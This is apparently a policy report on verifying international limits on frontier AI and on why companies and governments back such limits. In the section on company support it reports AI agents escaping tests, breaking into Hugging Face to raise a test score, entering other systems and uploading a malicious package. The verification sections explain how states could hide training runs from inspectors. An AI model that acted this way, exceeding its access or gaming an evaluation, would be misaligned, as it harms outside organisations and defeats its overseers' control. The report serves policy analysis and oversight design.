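| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 140 kW | 4 months | 32 years | Probably difficult |
| 16 | 22 kW | 2 years | 200 years | Difficult |

A cap of 10^26 FLOP would be fairly easy to check from outside, because breaking it within a few months would require a cluster that intelligence agencies could probably find. But a thousand chips could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, using no more electricity than a large office building. MIRI chose the lower cap to leave a margin for error and for better algorithms, which makes the treaty much harder to verify.

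### Ways of checking

| Method | What it can reveal | How intrusive it is | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | How many chips exist and who first bought them | Low, though suppliers have to disclose their customers | Usable now, but weak on resold or smuggled chips |
| Satellite and power data | Large data centres, declared or not | Very low | Usable now, down to perhaps 10,000 chips |
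| On-site inspection | What a known site contains and does | Very high | Possible now, but untried between rivals |
| Location or usage reports from chips | Chips that have moved, and perhaps forbidden training | Low to moderate | Basic location checks exist; secure usage reports are probably years away |
| Checks on declared workloads | False accounts of what declared chips did | Moderate | Mostly at the research stage |
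| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and forbidden research | Low for companies, potentially high for researchers | Usable now, with unpredictable results |

Supply-chain records would work much like the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. Officials would add up all the chips that factories had made, subtract those that owners had declared or destroyed, and look for the rest. Chips have serial numbers, so they are easier to count than plutonium in a plant's pipes, but a small gap could still matter. If factories had made 20 million H100-equivalents and governments could account for 99 per cent of them, a single owner holding the missing 200,000 could complete a 10^26-FLOP training run in six days.

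A server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. If the reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the question, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. A slow reply does not show whether the chip is near or far, since the network may just be busy. Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported chips, and that December Nvidia announced optional software that can show owners where their chips are. Both efforts target smuggling. Checking compliance with a treaty would be harder, because a government that wanted to cheat could help the chip's owner defeat the location check.

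Usage reports would have to survive the same kind of attack. The MIRI draft cites a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that it would take two to five years to develop chip-based controls that could withstand attacks by a skilled government that feared getting caught. MIRI saw little progress over the following year and kept the estimate at two to five more years. Less secure versions might take only months. Engineers could probably add the controls to existing chips within another year or two if governments knew where the chips were.

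Inspectors would check declared workloads by asking a data centre to log everything its chips did. They would then repeat randomly chosen parts of the logged work on chips they trust and compare the results. If 1 per cent of the entries were false, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. These checks would make it risky to lie about a large training run, but they would not cover chips that aren't in the log.

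### Inspectors inside the labs

The most ambitious version of on-site inspection needs no new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies. They could question staff, examine hardware and read internal messages, code and records of computer use. Most of these companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors could use the existing systems and have AI agents help them read the material.

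Inspectors with that much access could enforce rules that satellites could not check, such as limits on how long AI agents may work without supervision or which skills a company may train into its models. A company would find it very hard to hide a large training run from inspectors who can see its job queue.

Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that a government might refuse inspections because its rival's inspectors would learn nearly everything about its most valuable technology, far more than they need to establish compliance. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets already leak through departing staff, published research and spies, so companies would lose little. It also points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads on each other's bases for more than two decades. But they could do that without learning how to build the weapons. And if spies could already get everything,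 neither government would need inspectors.

Companies have started to accept outsiders on a smaller scale. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would monitor how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. This would give inspectors practice, but Anthropic would be admitting them voluntarily, and none of them would report to a rival government.

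### What inspectors could miss

Many AI chips were shipped before anyone proposed registering them, and governments have already lost track of some. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took at least 10,000 AI chips into China in 2024, and possibly several hundred thousand. A register would therefore be missing an unknown number of chips from the start. Those chips would matter less over time, because AI chips usually last only a few years, but a secret project might need them for only months.

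A developer could also evade the limits by splitting a training run between small clusters. In theory, ten clusters of 16 chips could perform 10^24 operations in 73 days, while a single cluster would need two years. In practice the ten clusters would take longer, because ordinary internet connections are much slower than those inside a data centre. The MIRI draft would restrict research on this kind of training to keep it slow, and would limit the memory as well as the speed of an unregistered cluster for the same reason.

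Telling training from ordinary use is easier, at least for now. Chips have to exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they run it. Inspectors could therefore allow a data centre only slow connections between its chips, so that it could serve customers but not train a large model. They could check the cables without watching every operation, as they can with the ballast tanks on oil tankers.

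Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success, blurs the distinction between training a model and running it. Much of the computing goes into the model's attempts at these tasks, which look a lot like ordinary use. Running an existing model may also be dangerous in itself if the model does AI research. MIRI expected such use to be much harder to monitor than training, but judged in August 2025 that existing models weren't capable enough for it to matter much. That judgement is out of date, because Anthropic now describes AI as increasingly building the next version of itself.

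Research on algorithms is the biggest gap in verification. One person with a computer can come up with a promising idea, and a test below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Scientists could detect illegal CFC production by measuring the gas from another country, but a new algorithm leaves no such trace. Inspectors might notice it if someone used it in a monitored training run, or a colleague might report it. Neither is likely if a government hides a small group of loyal researchers at a military site.

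### Measuring the model instead

All these checks measure what goes into a model, but governments are worried about what it can do. MIRI would rather limit abilities directly, but chose to limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure somewhere between inputs and abilities in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

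Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a huge collection of text. Later, it learns to solve problems and follow instructions, mostly through reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage. Testers give it text it wasn't trained on and record the probability it gave to each piece of text that actually came next. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the negative of the average logarithm of these probabilities, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

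overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to make major discoveries in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the right continuation rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 per cent. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, which would be about 50 per cent. Small changes in the score can therefore mean a great deal, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

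Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measures. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since called for safeguards before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

A major advantage of limiting perplexity rather than compute is that companies can't get round the limit by finding a better algorithm. If a company learns to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the compute, the FLOP count falls but the perplexity score stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, making this point.

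Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures on 4 December but raised three objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but says a limit based on it would also need other measures.

The first objection to a limit on loss is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

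Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A company could train a model in a way that makes its loss look worse without making it less capable. Companies usually want good test scores, but a limit would give them a reason to want bad ones. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

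OpenAI's record supports the first objection. Mowshowitz notes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, its models' perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024 as they had before, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason before answering. A perplexity limit just strict enough to rule out GPT-4.5 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may be a better guide now than it was.

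Scores are also hard to compare across companies, which divide text into pieces in different ways and train on different data. OpenAI tested its models on a fairly small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of its graph is partly an artefact of the measurement. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that low perplexity doesn't guarantee correct predictions. An inspector could solve some of these problems with a secret, standard test, but would need access to the model before the company finished training it.

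A cap on compute has a milder version of the same weakness. The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so companies can't avoid the cap by shifting compute to it. But the draft doesn't count the compute a finished model uses for longer reasoning about a question. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws built around larger pretraining runs were becoming less effective as companies turned to this kind of reasoning.

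Kaplan would also track finished models' overall ability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the dangers people fear, but they can't be taken until the model exists, when somebody could already steal or misuse it. A regulator could combine the measures, using compute to decide which training runs need permission, loss to monitor runs in progress, and ability tests to decide whether the company may use the finished model. A company would then have to get around all three checks to cheat.

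### Is that enough?

According to AI Frontiers, existing verification methods could support a delay of many years if the United States and China wanted one. The technical claim seems right for a crude limit. The two governments could ban training runs much larger than today's, put inspectors in the few companies able to attempt them, and compare chip sales with what those companies declare. Anyone attempting such a run in secret would need a large data centre, which intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding.

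MIRI likewise judged that its treaty would work if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that advances in AI could undermine it. Its draft assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes four months to train on 10,000 H100s today could be trained in the same time on about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. At the tenfold rate that Epoch AI's Anson Ho considers most likely, it would need only 100 in two years. A limit that relies on finding large data centres could therefore fail within a few years unless governments also slowed research on algorithms, and limits on that research are the hardest for them to check.

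*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher, who helped write the draft, lists about 400 open research questions, including how governments could monitor the chips they already know about and whether controlling AI through compute is viable. Sceptics quoted by AI Frontiers add that checks which protect companies' secrets aren't yet secure against a determined state. Governments could start with human inspectors and switch to devices later, but only if better devices are ready before small clusters become dangerous.

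The United States and China could begin testing ways to check a limit on AI development before agreeing on one. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but argued for years about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure a test on its territory. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits this experiment with helping arms control progress, and the treaty took effect in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar trial at one data centre in each country, with one team trying to hide a training run and the other trying to find it.

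## When do companies support rules on their own industry?

Inspectors could check a data centre much more easily if its owner wanted the check to succeed. In 2026 the leaders of several frontier AI companies asked governments for ways to slow the whole industry, including their own companies. Companies in other industries have asked for regulation before, usually for several reasons at once. Those reasons affect which rules a company will accept and how long it will support them.

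### Reasons to want a rule

A company that faces many different rules may prefer a single one. American car makers came to support federal limits on exhaust fumes in the 1960s, after California had begun to set its own and other states looked likely to follow. Shipowners today want a global fuel rule partly because it could replace regional carbon charges.

A company may also support a rule that burdens its rivals more than itself. Suppose safety audits cost every AI developer $50 million a year. A developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on audits, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Competitors complained that the law's advertising limits would protect the lead of Philip Morris's Marlboro brand.

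Regulation can also protect a company from lawsuits and scandal. In the 1950s American manufacturers were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because a single accident could have bankrupted them, so in 1957 Congress capped their liability. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's reactors, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

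DuPont came to support a ban on CFCs when it expected to have replacements to sell. Some executives may also support rules because they are afraid of what they are making. Someone who runs an AI company and thinks superintelligence could kill everyone has the same reason to want a rule as anybody else.

A company would make much the same speech whichever of these reasons it had, so its conduct is better evidence.

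| Motive | Conduct that would point to it |
|---|---|
| One rule in place of many | The company backs a national law only if it cancels state laws |
| Higher costs for rivals | It favours licences and fixed fees, and opposes rules that bind the market leader most |
| Protection from liability or scandal | It asks for legal immunity in return, and loses interest when the scandal fades |
| A replacement to sell | It invests in the replacement first, and wants a deadline that suits its own factories |
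| Fear of the harm | It gives up revenue before any rule requires it, and backs rules that hurt it more than its rivals |

### Bootleggers, Baptists and captured regulators

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral and commercial motives can support the same law. Parts of the United States banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these bans on religious grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Without the two groups ever having to meet, the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a ban, and the bootleggers could quietly help pay for the politicians' campaigns.

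On this theory, the commercial supporters care most about the details. A ban on Sunday drinking might have suited the Baptists just as well as a ban on Sunday sales, but it would have been bad for the bootleggers. Similarly, in 1977 Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air. Mining companies and unions in the eastern states wanted power stations to keep buying their high-sulphur coal, and the scrubber requirement gave new stations less reason to switch to low-sulphur coal. The public got cleaner air but paid more for it than necessary.

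Companies can also gain influence over a rule after it exists. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and use it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. The agency that licensed American airlines admitted no new major carriers between 1938 and 1978. Officials can be captured without bribery because they depend on companies for information and may hope to work for them later. AI regulators would be especially vulnerable to capture, since AI companies pay experts far more than governments do and have models that nobody outside the companies has seen.

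But critics can allege capture too easily. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2013 book on the subject, say a claim of capture needs evidence that an industry pushed a policy away from the public interest, not just that it liked the result. They also point out that an industry can capture a government to weaken its rules.

### From a warning in June to a delay in November

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the report warned that within two years AI might design and train its own successors with less and less human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wanted a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow down, in which each company could check that the others were complying. Headlines such as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic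 calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) instead made the report sound like a demand to stop at once.

OpenAI followed within days. Chief executive Sam Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

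OpenAI's escaped agents broke into companies including Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. They attacked Hugging Face to get a better score on an internal test. On 28 July, a few days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that there is no way yet for them to do it together.

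The first 1,134 signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's staff, about 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that hardly anyone from Elon Musk's xAI had signed.

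Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, Axios reported. OpenAI was more cautious, saying that the world might "at some point in the future" need to pace AI and that the US government should lead the work. The wording was broad enough for people with conflicting views to sign. One OpenAI researcher who signed thought the world might soon need an indefinite ban on AI development, while another opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause.

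More incidents came to light over the summer. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet during tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), in one of these cases a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to the public library that Python programmers download code from. Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

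In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down now. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted as a group, sacrificing themselves for its success. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

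Amodei proposed three steps with different conditions. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but they would need government help because some of this was "legally challenging". Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, provided they could verify it. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

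Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Musk also supported Amodei. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

A written agreement followed on 29 September, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four checks that the companies accepted: controls on their models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI, and companies face no legal penalty for ignoring them. Companies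 that disagree about much else could accept the accord, much as governments accept the treaties Barrett calls "broad but shallow".

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which Pachocki's perplexity measure would help define. The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had caused the delay.

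Anthropic was also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one. It was moving more than 100 people to safety work, according to a Chinese news report, 杨's *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (2026).

### The companies on the other side

In the week before the July pacing statement, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others supported an open letter arguing that open-weight models are the way to make AI safe. The letter argued that outsiders can examine a published model for faults, that defenders can use the same tools as attackers, and that a few companies don't get to decide what everyone else may have. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the rival companies' talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to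 slow AI*. Meta's chief scientist signed the pacing statement the same day.

Supporters of open models have reason to worry about pacing, even though the July statement does not mention them and OpenAI wants the open-source community involved. Nobody can recall a published model, so a limit on frontier AI would probably have to stop developers from publishing the most capable models, or at least delay their release.

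Nvidia and Microsoft, like their opponents, have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips for training and running models, and Microsoft rents out computers for the same purpose. Nvidia would probably lose more from a slowdown than any AI developer, because developers could keep selling the models they already have. Its position is closer to the oil producers' position in the shipping talks than to the shipowners'.

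Opponents of AI regulation have spent far more on politics than its supporters. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. Meta also spent more than $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, though that total covers all issues, not just AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

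Leading the Future says it favours one national framework over a patchwork of state laws. A company could reasonably want this, but it can also be a way to have no rules at all, if the state laws are removed and Congress never replaces them. Motives are hard to infer from statements. Brockman, for example, helped fund a campaign against state AI laws and, a year later, proposed limits on how capable AI may become. He may have changed his mind, or he may think states are the wrong bodies to write such rules.

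A company's response to a specific bill is usually better evidence of whether it supports regulation than its general principles are. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that Congress should make the rules. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic endorsed the weaker law that California passed a year later.

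### Could they simply stop?

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote after the July statement, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories answer that if one company stopped, its customers would move to the others and AI would advance almost as fast. Amodei estimates that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese developers seldom trail them by more than a year. A company that dropped out would also have less money for safety research and less influence over the rest of the industry.

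This is the free-riding problem again. The answer is sound up to a point, but any developer can give it, even a reckless one, so it would excuse any speed. It also treats the choice as all or nothing, while Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company can slow down a little by itself. If its lead over the next company were three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

The gap between what Anthropic does and what it wants every company to do gives a rough idea of how much restraint it thinks it can manage alone. It waits 14 days before letting a new model help build the next one, but wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new model every six months, 14 days would be 8 per cent of that time, and 60 to 90 days would be a third to a half.

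Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying pretraining. They don't know whether it would otherwise have started in November, and Anthropic could use the chips for something else in the meantime. Moving 100 people is a clearer sacrifice, although Anthropic had about 5,600 employees in July.

Some restraint may also help a company recruit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that many people joined Anthropic because of its safety practices, and that rivals copied those practices after hearing this from candidates they had lost. AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, thousands of whom are worried about AI. A small delay could therefore benefit a company commercially even if its leaders were not worried at all.

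### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Critics have often accused large companies of using safety rules to keep out newcomers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei may be sincere but doubts that the industry can regulate itself. He also notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it asked for AI development to slow down.

The accusation that leading companies support rules to protect their lead is more convincing for some proposals than for others. A limit on the speed of AI development that applies equally to everyone suits the leader because it keeps companies in their present order. A ceiling on ability lets the others catch up while the leader waits. OpenAI's November proposal would have this effect, at least until the companies agree to raise the ceiling. Anthropic's proposed waiting period is mixed, because it would apply to every company but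 would most set back the one whose models are best at AI research.

Some of Anthropic's other positions fit its commercial interests better. It did not sign the open-weights letter, though it says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as Willison notes. In its reply to the letter, it called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which lets competitors copy some of a model's abilities cheaply. Anthropic gives national security as its reason, and that may well be true, but the crackdown would also protect a company that sells access to a closed model.

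A joint slowdown could even raise the leading companies' profits, though it would disappoint investors who expected much better models. Suppose two developers each spend $20 billion a year on their next models, mainly to avoid falling behind each other. If both cut this to $10 billion, each saves $10 billion a year without losing customers to the other.

A company's financial interest in regulation doesn't make the danger less real. The Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales may have been right about Sunday drinking, even though bootleggers profited from the bans. A government that suspects mixed motives can take the companies' warning seriously and write the details of the rules itself. For example, it could exempt small developers from audits, or pay for the evaluators so that companies cannot choose lenient ones.

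### Warnings and share offerings

According to Fudan University, Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before its June report. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and it announced its training delay eleven days later. The same critic writes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to postpone the share offering.

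A company trying to raise its share price would not normally ask governments to slow its growth. This counts against the usual version of the criticism, which is that the warnings were advertising because a company that says its product may soon be dangerously powerful is also saying that it is powerful. The delay is harder to judge, because Anthropic announced it after investors had bought their shares. *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI put off its own offering until 2027 as its leaders were endorsing the slowdown. That does not suggest they expected the warnings to help them sell shares.

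The timing is weak evidence either way. AI companies have been raising money almost continuously, so nearly any statement they make will be made close to a sale of shares. The offering matters more because Anthropic now has public shareholders, who may object to future delays.

### Promises that depend on everyone else

In his November essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". On 6 December he wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that he would support a truly global and verifiable pause. He put the chances of China joining at "very low" and added "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought it more realistic that democracies would slow themselves while restricting China's access to technology, and that China would limit its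 own AI because AI could threaten the Communist Party.

The two statements are partly compatible. One of Amodei's reasons against a pause was that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and a verified global pause would prevent that. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would still apply to a global pause, so his position seems to have changed somewhat.

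Promising to support a rule under certain conditions has a low expected cost if those conditions are unlikely to be met. If a global pause would cost a company $50 billion and had a 2 per cent chance of happening, promising to join would have an expected cost of $1 billion. A company could afford that whether it was truly frightened of AI or only wanted to look responsible.

Making restraint conditional on the restraint of others is not itself a sign of bad faith, however. Minimum-participation clauses in treaties let a country restrain itself only if enough others do, and the same reasoning applies to companies. A better test is whether a company gives anything up to help meet the condition. Anthropic's use of outside evaluators counts in its favour, because admitting them makes it harder for the company to object to similar checks later. Its support for export controls may work against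 a pause, because China could see a deal with those controls in place as a way to keep it behind.

Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison between these evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish the banks. Anthropic invited its evaluators, who have no such power behind them. By November Amodei was asking for legislation that would require evaluators, audits and speed limits, which partly answers the objection.

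### Why the companies can't just agree among themselves

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement to restrict output much like one to fix prices, and usually condemn it without weighing its benefits. They can fine a company $100 million or more and send executives to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses. A promise between OpenAI and Anthropic not to train their next models before a certain date could look like an agreement to restrict output, particularly if it also saved both companies money.

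Good intentions may not make an agreement to limit competition legal. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against it and said that anyone who thought competition was dangerous should take the matter to Congress. Authorities have also pursued companies for jointly holding back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

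A court might treat a pause by AI companies more leniently, because they would be trying to make time for safety improvements, whereas those car makers were avoiding them. But no company can be sure of that in advance. The law does generally allow competitors to cooperate in weaker ways, by sharing information about accidents, developing safety standards and lobbying the government together, as they did in July.

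*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should stop work on it and tell other developers, who would stop similar work until they have adequate safeguards. Developers could do this voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract, or hire the same auditor, or a government could require it by law. Of these options, a contract between competitors carries the greatest risk under competition law. A legal requirement avoids this risk because each company is obeying the government rather than making an agreement with its rivals. In a survey that the paper cites, 93 per cent of 51 experts thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities.

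Amodei wants the US government to waive competition law for this purpose. Congress could pass an exemption, and the Defense Production Act already gives some protection to companies that follow government-approved voluntary agreements. An informal promise from the Justice Department would protect companies less, since customers could still sue and the next administration might not keep it. Any exemption would have to be narrow, or companies could also use it to agree on prices.

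Even a perfect waiver would only allow the companies to make an agreement. It would not stop one of them from leaving when it saw a chance to get ahead, and it would have no effect on Chinese developers or on American companies that had never joined.

### How much does their support matter?

The ballast-tank rule and the stalled shipping talks suggest that company support is neither necessary nor sufficient for regulation. It has helped most when it gave politicians information or political cover they lacked, as when American chemical makers pressed the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention.

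AI companies could help regulators because they know more than anyone else about what their unreleased models can do, and inspectors would have to rely on the companies' staff to explain unfamiliar systems. Their warnings are also more credible because they have so much to lose from a slowdown. When OpenAI and Anthropic ask for limits, Nvidia and Meta can no longer claim to speak for the whole industry.

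Most of what AI companies have promised so far either requires little of them or is conditional, and their support for regulation could fade if growth slows or shareholders complain. A bill with fixed waiting periods and real penalties would test that support much better than another open letter. If the US government wanted such a law, it could impose it on the few American companies at the frontier without their agreement, so their support matters more while the government is undecided.

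## Would the United States, China and other countries accept common limits on AI?

No government has yet accepted a binding international limit on how capable AI may become or how fast companies may develop it. The United States and China, home to nearly all the leading developers, have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents and to continue their talks.

### What governments have agreed

The current talks began as part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The two sides did not discuss chip export controls. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China,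 US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had also met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but regular talks did not follow.

A few days later China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Donald Trump in Washington. Both governments then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general, where China uses "AI".

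The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

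The next round of the dialogue was due in November, but it is unconfirmed whether it took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column published on 24 November, still described it as due that month. Chinese negotiators had left the details for that round because they were short of time in September, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary called for the two sides to define a "major risk" and to settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't.

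Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but did not define it. They also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which does not explain what the guardrails are. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. The new understanding seems to extend one from 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

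| Agreement | Who has described it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel (September) | Both governments | Nothing |
| Regular dialogue (September) | Both governments | Nothing |
| Humans in major military decisions (November) | Bessent | Military use of AI, not its development |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Press reports | Unknown |

None of these is a treaty, which would need 67 votes in the US Senate. A president can make an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president can cancel it, so China would have reason to doubt that American restraint would last.

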